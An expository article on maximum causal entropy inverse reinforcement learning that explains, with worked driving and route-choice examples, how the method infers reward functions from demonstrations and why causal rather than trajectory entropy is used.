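# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from demonstrations and approximating the method in large state spaces

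## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, from a record of someone's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Researchers usually turn to IRL because people can do many tasks for which they could not write a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could both drive competently but doubted that they could specify a reward for driving well.

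Brian Ziebart and co-workers introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in 2010. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. It models the demonstrator (the person or program whose behaviour is recorded, often called the "expert" in the literature) as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, and most of this section explains why a method for inferring rewards needs to allow for them.

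### Route choice as a decision process

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled how 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh chose their routes. They treated route choice as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. The *state* is the road segment the cab is on, and their map had over 300,000 segments. An *action* is a move at an intersection, such as a left turn. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The dynamics are deterministic in the Pittsburgh model, so a driver who turns left onto a street is then on that street. A model with missed exits or sudden road closures would have random dynamics.

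A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory*, τ, is the sequence of states and actions from start to end, here a single trip. Its probability multiplies together the chance of the starting state, the policy's choices and the dynamics' outcomes:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The *reward* r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. For a taxi it is mostly negative, because driving takes time, uses fuel and causes stress, and these penalties stop at the destination. The *horizon* T is the number of steps that count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *return* of a trajectory is its total discounted reward, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), and an optimal policy maximises the expected return.

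### Why the inverse problem is ill-posed

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. The main difficulty they identified was degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, and the zero reward is always a valid but useless solution.

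Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds terms that cancel along a route. But Gleave and Toyer point out that other differences between rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. If no cab in the data entered a certain suburb, a fitted reward can assign almost any penalty to its streets, provided the penalty is high enough to explain why the cabs stayed out. A planner taking a passenger to that suburb would then choose its route there using arbitrary penalties.

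### Copying actions instead

Behavioural cloning avoids these problems by not inferring a reward. It fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning, and needs neither the dynamics nor a planner. Its known weakness is covariate shift. A small error carries the learner into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the learner has no data and errs again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone may learn to turn right at one particular intersection, but it has little basis for choosing a turn at an intersection missing from the demonstrations. A learner that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route there too.

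In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained a classifier to predict a teacher's next move on overhead maps for outdoor robots. It was typically right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, yet the paths it produced matched the teacher's poorly. Even at 85 per cent accuracy, a classifier would get twenty moves in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. They also reported difficulty engineering good features for the classifier, so the poor match partly reflects that difficulty.

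Abbeel and Ng made a similar comparison on a 128-by-128 grid, with rewards attached to a few of its 64 blocks. Inferring a reward took far fewer demonstrations than copying did to approach the demonstrator's performance. The comparison favoured their method, though, because the copying rule acted at random in any state it had not seen, and the true reward had exactly the form that the method assumed. Cloning can also be improved. In the DAgger algorithm, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, the learner acts, the demonstrator labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data. This takes more of the demonstrator's time, and it still yields no reward that anyone could reuse for a different robot or a changed road network.

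### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is linear: r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of k measurable quantities, the *features*, and θ is an unknown list of weights. For the Pittsburgh taxis there were 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these quantities along a trajectory:

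μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with actions drawn from π

Write μ_D for the demonstrator's totals, and suppose that a learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of them. The guarantee then takes two lines:

expected return of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = θ · μ(π)

| θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_D | ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖ ≤ ε, for any weights with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1

Because the reward is linear in the features, the weights can be taken outside the expectation, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the difference in return between the learner and the demonstrator by the norm of the weights times the distance between their expected feature totals. If the totals match exactly, the learner earns the same return as the demonstrator under every reward that is linear in those features, including the unknown true one. The number of demonstrations that suffices for a good estimate of the demonstrator's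 totals, μ_D, grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states. If the true reward is only nearly linear, the loss is at most proportional to its largest departure from linearity.

Their algorithm finds such a policy iteratively. Each round finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the set. The rounds repeat until the margin falls below ε. The designer then picks one policy by inspection or mixes several by choosing one at random at the start of each trajectory.

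Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations each time, and for the nasty style the weight learned for collisions was positive. The learned weights are less trustworthy than the behaviour. For a style that kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weights penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28), though nothing in the style favours either. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

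### What the totals leave open

Many policies share the same feature totals. Suppose a driver has three routes to the airport, the only features are motorway miles and turns, and there is no discounting. Over ten days the driver takes route A six times and route B four times.

| Route | Motorway miles | Turns | Driver's record | Another mixture with the same averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 60% | 20% |
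| B | 6 | 6 | 40% | 0% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0% | 80% |

Both mixtures average 8.4 motorway miles and 3.6 turns, as do infinitely many mixtures in between. The guarantee holds for all of them and gives no reason to prefer one, but the choice matters a great deal for predicting the driver's next trip. Ziebart and colleagues criticised feature matching in general because it has no rule for choosing among the policies, or mixtures of policies, that fit.

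The driver's inconsistency in the same record also complicates the search for a reward. A and B can both be optimal only if they have equal returns, which requires a motorway mile and a turn to have the same weight. Miles and turns add up to 12 on every route, so C then ties with them as well. The only linear rewards that make this driver optimal therefore give all three routes equal returns, even though the driver plainly leans towards A.

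### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues had proposed a stricter test, maximum margin planning, to rule out trivial rewards. The demonstrated path must earn more reward than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how bad the alternative is. A loss measures this badness, for example by counting the states on the alternative path that the teacher did not visit. Among the weights that pass, the method takes the smallest. Some demonstrations will fail any such test, so each one gets a slack variable, which permits a shortfall but penalises it. The zero reward produces no margin, so it now incurs this penalty.

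This worked well on clear demonstrations. The method learned to keep to the road on a new stretch of map from a single example path on satellite imagery, and it learned to stay hidden among the trees from a different example. Ratliff and colleagues wanted weights that make a planner reproduce the teacher's paths on maps it has not seen, and they did not claim that a true reward exists.

Gammelli and colleagues consider the method's handling of imperfect demonstrations an advantage, because slack lets it return an informative reward where Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may return all zeros. Ziebart and colleagues report that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Both assessments can be right, as the airport driver example shows.

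Let d be the weight on a motorway mile minus the weight on a turn, so that A beats C by 2d and B by 4d. Ask for a margin of 1 over any other route, and treat each day as one example. For d between 0 and 0.5, a day on route A falls short by 1 − 2d and a day on route B by 1 + 4d. The average shortfall is

0.6 (1 − 2d) + 0.4 (1 + 4d) = 1 + 0.4d

This is smallest at d = 0, and values of d outside the range only make it larger. The smallest weights with d = 0 are all zero, so the method returns the useless reward even though the driver prefers A by three to two. Had the driver taken A on seven days and B on three, the average would have been 1 − 0.2d, and the method would have chosen a positive d and predicted route A every time. Slack therefore handles occasional lapses but fails when the demonstrator persistently mixes choices. Even when it works, the method outputs a single best route and gives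 no probability for the others.

Ziebart and colleagues tested several methods on 7,403 real taxi trips held back from training and found moderate differences in accuracy. The most likely route under their own probabilistic model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

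### The principle of maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues chose among the distributions that match the demonstrator's totals by using a rule that the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Of all the probability distributions consistent with what is known, the rule selects the one with the highest entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, so the rule adds no preference that the data do not require.

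Jaynes later illustrated it with a loaded die, in lectures he gave in 1962. In the wording of Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, one learns only that the average number of spots over many tosses was 4.5, where an honest die would average 3.5, and has to assign probabilities to the next toss. A die that lands only on four and five, half the time each, would fit this average, and so would one that lands on one 30 per cent of the time and on six otherwise. Choosing either distribution would mean assuming far more than the average shows.

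Maximising entropy subject to the known average takes one multiplier, θ, for the average and another, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each face x to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + θx + λ = 0, and hence p(x) = exp(θx) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θx) over the six faces. An average of 4.5 requires θ ≈ 0.37, and the probabilities from one to six are about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Every face stays possible, and each is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it.

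Gleave and Toyer use a game to justify choosing the maximum entropy distribution. A forecaster announces probabilities and is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens, while an adversary picks the true distribution from those with the right average of x. The logarithm of the maximum entropy forecast is linear in x, so its expected penalty depends only on the average of x, which is fixed, and the adversary cannot raise it. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, the adversary can make the expected penalty higher by choosing the maximum entropy distribution as the true one.

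Frieden (1985) challenged the rule in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*. He solved the die problem by Bayesian estimation and got answers that differ radically from Jaynes's and that he judged much more probable. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) describes the die as a simple illustration of the procedure, which is less than a proof. Frieden's objection applies to anyone who takes Jaynes's result as the die's actual bias. It doesn't refute the game argument, which claims only that the rule gives the forecast with the best worst case.

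For the airport driver, the average number of motorway miles takes the place of the average number of spots. Maximum entropy gives A a probability of about 0.44, C 0.32 and B 0.24, with d ≈ 0.15. The weights are no longer zero, and they reflect the driver's preference. But C, which the driver never took, gets nearly a third of the probability because its two feature values match an average of A's and B's. A richer list of features could distinguish C from that average.

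The multipliers now serve as reward weights. A route's probability rises exponentially with its return, so routes with equal returns are equally likely and suboptimal demonstrations remain possible. This is straightforward on a road map with deterministic dynamics, where the driver's choices alone determine the route. When the dynamics are random, the entropy of whole trajectories includes uncertainty about the outcomes of actions as well as about the driver's choices. The 2010 method therefore maximises causal entropy, which is the summed uncertainty of each action given only what the demonstrator knows when choosing it.

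## Causal entropy and why the order of information matters

Gleave and Toyer use a map with four locations to show what goes wrong when a model mixes chance with a driver's choices. They simplified the example from one in Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). The driver starts at s₀. The safe route passes through s₁ and always reaches the destination, s₂, on the second step. The shortcut takes one step and leads to the destination half the time and to s₃, which can be thought of as a flooded road, the other half.

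### Three entropies

Suppose for now that the driver takes each route half the time. Let S be the sequence of states and A the sequence of actions. An observer's uncertainty about the trip depends on what the observer already knows.

- *Trajectory entropy*, H(S, A) = E[ −log p(τ) ], is the uncertainty about the whole record of states and actions, for an observer who knows only the policy and the dynamics.
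- *Conditional entropy*, H(A | S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₀ … S_T, A₀ … Aₜ₋₁), is the uncertainty about the actions for an observer who has the complete list of states, including those that came after each action.
- *Causal entropy*, H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₀ … Sₜ, A₀ … Aₜ₋₁), is the summed uncertainty about each action for an observer who has seen only the states and actions so far.

If the policy depends only on the current state, each term of the causal entropy reduces to H(Aₜ | Sₜ). With discounting, Gleave and Toyer multiply the term for step t by γᵗ, the same factor that applies to rewards. For the driver, in bits, the values are:

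| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 1.5 | Three possible trips, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ |
| Causal entropy | 1 | One choice between two equally likely routes |
| Conditional entropy | 0 | The list of states reveals which route the driver took |

The conditional entropy is zero even though the driver chose at random. Every policy has zero conditional entropy on any deterministic map where different turns lead to different streets, so maximising conditional entropy could not single out a policy.

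### Directed information

Causal entropy comes from information theory. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s, which Marko applied to the social behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990. Ordinary mutual information measures how much two sequences reveal about each other, without regard to order. Directed information from X to Y adds up what the X values so far reveal about each new Y value:

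I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁ … Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁)

Tsur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a series of n fair coin tosses and a second series in which each entry gives the result of the next toss. The mutual information between the two series is n − 1 bits. The directed information from the second series to the tosses is also n − 1 bits, but in the other direction it is zero, because the tosses so far don't help predict the next entry.

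Similarly, actions affect later states. The state after a turn onto the shortcut is evidence about the turn, but the driver could not have used it when deciding. Causal entropy leaves out this later evidence, which conditional entropy includes. Massey's conservation law implies that causal entropy exceeds conditional entropy by exactly the directed information from past actions to states, which is 1 bit in the driver's case.

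Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) built the new method on this theory in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The method selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations.

### A bonus for uncertain outcomes

Taking the negative logarithm of a trajectory's probability and averaging splits the trajectory entropy into two parts, one for the policy and one for the dynamics. For a fixed starting state,

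H(S, A) = H(A ‖ S) + Σₜ H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

The second part is the randomness of the dynamics. In the example it is half a bit, because the driver takes the shortcut half the time and the shortcut's outcome has one bit of uncertainty.

A policy that maximises expected return plus trajectory entropy therefore earns a bonus for choosing actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose two roads have the same expected return, but one leads to a single parking bay and the other to one of ten equally likely bays. The second road earns a bonus of ln 10, so the policy takes it ten times as often, even if drivers have no preference for uncertainty. A designer could change the prediction just by dividing a car park into more states. If a real driver used both roads equally, a reward fitted under this policy model would need a spurious penalty of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on the ten-bay road.

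*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes causal entropy as removing this "bonus entropy". When the dynamics are deterministic, as in the Pittsburgh taxi model, there is no bonus entropy to remove, so trajectory entropy equals causal entropy.

### The risky shortcut

With rewards added to the map, arriving at the destination gives 1 and arriving at the flooded road gives −100. The discount factor is 0.1. The safe route arrives one step later than the shortcut, so its return is 0.1. The shortcut's return is either 1 or −100, with an average of −49.5.

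In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation for random dynamics. It weights each trajectory by the exponential of its return, multiplied by the probabilities of its chance outcomes.

| Trip | Return | Chance | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.1 | 1 | e^0.1 = 1.105 | 44.8% |
| Shortcut, destination | 1 | ½ | e/2 = 1.359 | 55.2% |
| Shortcut, flood | −100 | ½ | e^−100/2 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost 0 |

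The model assigns the shortcut a probability of 55 per cent, despite its terrible expected return. No policy can produce a successful shortcut on 55 per cent of trips, because even a driver who always took the shortcut would reach the destination that way only half the time. The preference for the shortcut appears at any discount below 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307.

The fault lies in how the model values an action with several possible outcomes. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that it uses the logarithm of the average exponentiated value, log E[exp V], where an ordinary planner would use the average value, E[V]. One very good outcome then dominates, however bad the others are. The shortcut's value is ln(½e + ½e^−100) ≈ 0.31, which is higher than the safe route's 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the risk-seeking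 to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics. The 2010 paper describes the agent as selecting the next state by incurring a penalty equal to the logarithm of that state's probability, and here the penalty for guaranteeing a dry road is only ln 2.

The 2008 paper stated that its approximation assumes that randomness in the dynamics has a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same whatever the chance outcomes. The shortcut example violates both assumptions. But the exact formula behind the approximation has a similar problem. It fixes all the chance outcomes in advance, applies the deterministic model to each case and averages the results. The shortcut gets a probability of e/(e + e^0.1), or 71 per cent, when the road will be dry, and practically zero when it will flood. The average is 36 per cent, which would be a reasonable prediction for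 a driver who knew before setting out whether the road would flood.

Maximum causal entropy keeps the chance outcomes at their real frequencies. Let p be the probability of the shortcut. With only one choice to make, the policy maximises

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + 0.1 (1 − p) − 49.5 p

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = e^−49.6, so p is about 3 in 10²². Using trajectory entropy in this expression would add a bonus of at most p ln 2, which would at most double p. The bonus for uncertain outcomes is therefore a separate fault, and the 55 per cent comes almost entirely from letting the model change the probabilities of chance outcomes. In longer problems, the value of an action must also include the entropy of later choices, which requires a recursion over soft values.

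In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the earlier one in a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each agent's attempted moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Each agent also liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others, so an evader would sometimes help its pursuer corner a more desirable target. For each of six settings of the game, the researchers trained both models on five 40-step trajectories and had them predict the actions in another. The causal model's predictions were consistently better. The test was small and used simulated agents, but it included the kind of randomness that should make the two models' predictions differ.

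### The case for maximising causal entropy

Avoiding a bad prediction on one map is not yet a reason to maximise causal entropy. The positive argument treats prediction as a game, as in the justification of ordinary maximum entropy, and has four premises:

1. The forecaster predicts each action knowing only the states and actions so far.
2. The penalty for each prediction is its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the action that the demonstrator takes. Penalties add up over the trajectory.
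3. The forecaster knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's exact feature expectations, and nothing else about the demonstrator's policy.
4. The forecaster wants the lowest expected penalty in the worst case, over all policies with those feature expectations.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that the best forecast under these conditions is the maximum causal entropy policy. Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give a short proof for the reverse problem, where the policy is known and the dynamics are not. The same steps work here. Let q be the forecast and p the demonstrator's true policy, chosen by an adversary from those that fit:

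min_q max_p E_p[ −Σₜ log q(aₜ | past) ] = max_p min_q E_p[ −Σₜ log q(aₜ | past) ] = max_p H_p(A ‖ S)

The first equality swaps the order of play, which duality permits. The forecaster now moves second and knows p. The best forecast of a known policy is that policy itself, and its expected log-loss is its causal entropy. All that remains is for the adversary to choose the policy with the highest causal entropy. (The formula in the 2010 paper lacks the minus sign.)

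The swap depends on convexity, and whether the maximisation problem is convex depends on the variables used. Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general, while Ziebart and colleagues, using different variables, treat it as convex. Feature expectations are not linear in the policy's separate step-by-step probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on a product of earlier action probabilities. They are linear in the products of those probabilities along each trajectory, which are the variables in the 2010 proof.

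The second premise, log-loss, has a natural meaning in betting. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, consider a gambler who receives a tip before each of n races between m horses. At fair odds, the gambler's highest expected growth in log wealth is n log m minus the causal entropy of the winners given the tips. If the winners are a driver's actions and the tips are the states, causal entropy is the growth the gambler loses by being unable to foresee the driver's choices. A gambler who had all the tips before the first race could do better, but someone predicting a driver's next action doesn't yet know the states that will follow it.

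Someone who cares about a different penalty, or more about typical demonstrators than the worst case, has less reason to accept the conclusion. The first premise is hard to dispute for live prediction. The third is the hardest to meet in practice because it requires known dynamics, suitable features and exact expectations.

### Known dynamics

*The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the method as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. The known process is the dynamics, and the guarantee depends on them. The logarithm of each predicted probability contains expectations about what will happen next. Without discounting, these expectations cancel along the trajectory if outcomes occur at the assumed rates. The total expected penalty then depends only on the feature expectations, so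 the adversary cannot increase it. If the real rates differ, the expectations no longer cancel and the guarantee can fail.

Later work relaxes this premise without removing it. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) covers demonstrators and learners who face different dynamics. A worst-case result still holds, but over a different set of policies. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) allows the dynamics to be uncertain within a known range and assumes they can vary separately for each state and action. In its log-loss result, the forecast and the dynamics within that range are chosen together to minimise the worst-case penalty, while the adversary chooses only the policy. The result therefore does not bound the penalty under the least favourable dynamics in the range.

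### Correct features

The theorem still holds when an important feature is left out, but its guarantee is weaker. With no features, every policy fits, and maximum causal entropy predicts every available action with equal probability. The worst-case penalty is then no better than that of guessing at random. At the other extreme, a separate feature for every combination of state, action and time would force the policy to copy the demonstrator's recorded frequencies. That gives a tight bound if the frequencies are exact, but it doesn't help in states that the demonstrator never visited.

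Chen and Ziebart describe the same trade-off, in which too many constraints lead to overfitting when data is limited, and constraints that are too loose lead to poor predictions. The theorem does not help in choosing which features to include. This is a substantial gap, because everything the forecaster knows about the demonstrator comes from the features.

### Exact expectations

Averages from a finite sample of real demonstrations can be impossible for any policy to match. Suppose a driver takes the shortcut on four trips out of ten and gets through on three of those four. The demonstrations then average 0.3 successful shortcuts and 0.1 floods per trip. Every policy on this map has equal expected numbers of each, so none can match these averages. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it requires constraints that some policy can satisfy.

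The 2010 paper avoids this problem by computing the demonstrator's totals from the known dynamics, using only the driver's choices from the data. If the driver takes the shortcut on four trips in ten, that counts as 0.2 successes and 0.2 floods per trip. This removes the effect of luck in the outcomes but not in the choices. If the driver happened never to take the shortcut in the sample, an exact match would give it zero probability, which requires an infinitely large penalty. The theorem's technical conditions exclude this case too, because they require every action to have nonzero probability.

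Both problems become manageable if the totals only have to match within a tolerance. Chen and Ziebart set the tolerance according to the sample size, which has the same effect as penalising large reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues had noted in 2008 that the sampling error in the totals has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Using many features therefore need not make the error much larger, provided that the demonstrations are a fair sample of the demonstrator's behaviour.

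### A rule for prediction and a claim about minds

The log-loss theorem allows the demonstrator to follow any policy with the right feature expectations, including one with no randomness, so it doesn't assume that people try to be unpredictable. A driver who always takes the motorway on weekdays and the back roads at weekends is regular, but looks random to a forecaster who doesn't know what day it is. The entropy then describes the forecaster's uncertainty. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey likewise advise reading the utilities in their model as "potentials" for inferring a probability distribution over decisions.

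Their experiments also used demonstrators who did not maximise entropy. The agents in the pursuit game followed optimal policies for randomly chosen time horizons. In another simulation, a mechanic tested and replaced car parts, choosing the action whose value was highest after Gaussian noise was added. Even with a tenth of the training data, the causal model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies.

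Economists derive the same choice probabilities from a different assumption about how people choose. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a person always picks the best action, but each action's value includes a private component that the analyst cannot see. One day the driver wants to pass a bakery, and the next day has a headache and avoids the motorway. If these components are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, averaging over them gives exactly the probabilities of the entropy model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two frameworks "nearly isomorphic" under the standard assumptions. The analyst therefore cannot tell from choice data whether the driver randomises or has hidden reasons.

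Inferring a reward requires more than predicting behavior well, because the analyst must assume how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if the inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does, the only allowable error in the causal entropy model is a wrong weight on the entropy term. Evidence about how people depart from the model therefore matters more for inferring rewards than for predicting behavior.

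A mistaken belief alone can distort the inferred reward. Suppose that the driver thinks the shortcut floods only once in 1,000 trips. The shortcut's expected return then seems to the driver to be 0.899, and a driver who maximises expected reward plus causal entropy takes it 69 per cent of the time. An analyst who uses the true odds and fixes the destination's reward at 1 can reproduce the 69 per cent only by giving the flooded road a reward of about +0.8. The forecasts for this junction would be accurate, but a planner using the same reward elsewhere would value ending up in a flood almost as much as reaching the destination.

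## Soft values and the policy they define

The maximum causal entropy policy gives each action a log-probability equal to the value of taking that action minus the value of the state. Both values include future entropy as well as future reward. Ziebart and colleagues proved this in 2010, and Gleave and Toyer work through the calculus for a finite horizon.

### From matched totals to a reward

Suppose a trip has T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1. The policy may depend on the step, because a driver with one move left can have reasons to act differently from a driver with twenty. The problem is to

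maximise H(A ‖ S) = E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to μ(π) = μ_D, and Σₐ πₜ(a | s) = 1 for every state and step

As with the loaded die, each constraint gets a multiplier, and adding the constraints to the objective gives the Lagrangian. With one multiplier for each feature, collected in the list θ, and the sum-to-one constraints left aside for now, it is

L(π, θ) = H(A ‖ S) + θ · ( μ(π) − μ_D )

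The demonstrator's totals, μ_D, don't depend on the learner's policy. For a fixed θ, the policy that maximises L therefore also maximises

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

This is expected return plus causal entropy, with θ · φ(s, a) as the reward. The multipliers again serve as reward weights, and they also measure how causal entropy changes with the constraints. At the solution, the weight on motorway miles is the rate at which causal entropy falls as the required number of motorway miles rises.

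### The backward recursion

The next step is to find the best policy for a fixed θ. Give the sum-to-one constraint for state s at step t a multiplier λₜ(s), and let ρₜ(s) be the discounted probability of being in that state at that step. Setting the derivative with respect to a single probability, πₜ(a | s), to zero gives

λₜ(s) + ρₜ(s) · [ θ · φ(s, a) + Fₜ(s, a) − log πₜ(a | s) − 1 ] = 0

The factor ρₜ(s) appears because a choice matters only as often as the driver faces it. Inside the brackets, θ · φ(s, a) is the immediate reward, and Fₜ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of all later rewards and entropy after taking action a. The last two terms are the derivative of −π log π, the action's own contribution to the entropy. Rearranging gives

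log πₜ(a | s) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)

where Qₜ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + Fₜ(s, a) is the soft Q-value, and Vₜ(s) = 1 − λₜ(s)/ρₜ(s) is the soft value. Vₜ(s) is the same for every action, so its only role is to make the probabilities sum to one. That requirement fixes it as the logarithm of the sum of exp Qₜ(s, a) over the actions.

Computing Fₜ directly would mean listing every possible future. But the formula for the policy also holds at the next step, where it implies that Q − log π = V whichever action the driver takes. The later rewards and entropy therefore collapse into the soft value of the next state, and four lines give the whole solution:

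Q at the last step: Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Q at earlier steps: Qₜ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

V at every step: Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

Policy: πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) )

A program computes the soft values backwards from the last step, which has no later steps to account for. It handles the dynamics by taking an ordinary average over next states, so one lucky outcome cannot dominate as it did in the flooded shortcut example.

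A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that the policy is the best one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves this by looking at one state at a time. For any list of action values x, the expected value of an action plus the entropy of the choice is a strictly concave function of the action probabilities. Its maximum is log Σ exp x, and only probabilities proportional to exp x attain it. Applying this result at the last step and then at each earlier one shows that the recursion finds the unique best policy for the given θ. Finding the θ that makes the totals match is a separate fitting problem.

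### Three routes and a shared first turn

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues used a small road network to show why a policy must account for the entropy of later choices. Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same return R. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and then fork, while route 3 leaves A by a different road.

At the fork, two equally good options remain, so the soft value there is ln 2 higher than the remaining return. At A, the soft Q-value of the shared road is therefore R + ln 2, and that of route 3 is R. So the driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

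Some earlier methods, including Bayesian versions of IRL, applied the exponential rule to ordinary Q-values instead. An ordinary Q-value is the expected return if the driver acts optimally after the current move, so the fork adds no value and both roads out of A are worth R.

| | Soft policy | Softmax over ordinary Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Shared road at A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Route 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Route 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
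| Route 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The second model can even make a worse route more likely than a better one. If the return of route 3 is lowered by 0.5, the second model still gives it a probability of 38 per cent, against 31 per cent for each of the two better routes. The soft policy gives 23 per cent to route 3 and 38 per cent to each of the others.

The 2008 model predicted the Pittsburgh taxi trips modestly better than the model with ordinary Q-values. Its most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route on 53.0 per cent of held-out trips, compared with 50.4 per cent for the other model. The average log-probability of a trip was −6.85 under the 2008 model and −7.91 under the other, which makes a typical trip nearly three times as likely under the 2008 model. Some of the gap in log-probability may come from the set-up, because Ziebart and colleagues spread their model's probability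 over a limited class of reasonably good routes.

The equal split is not always sensible. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) argue that if routes 1 and 2 separate only for the last few metres, people would see them as one route. A better prediction would then be 1/4 for each of them and 1/2 for the third route. Under deterministic dynamics, the standard model makes the ratio of two routes' probabilities depend only on their returns, however much road they share with each other or with a third route. Causal entropy still gives a bonus for dividing a car park into ten bays when the driver picks the bay, though not when the bay is picked by chance.

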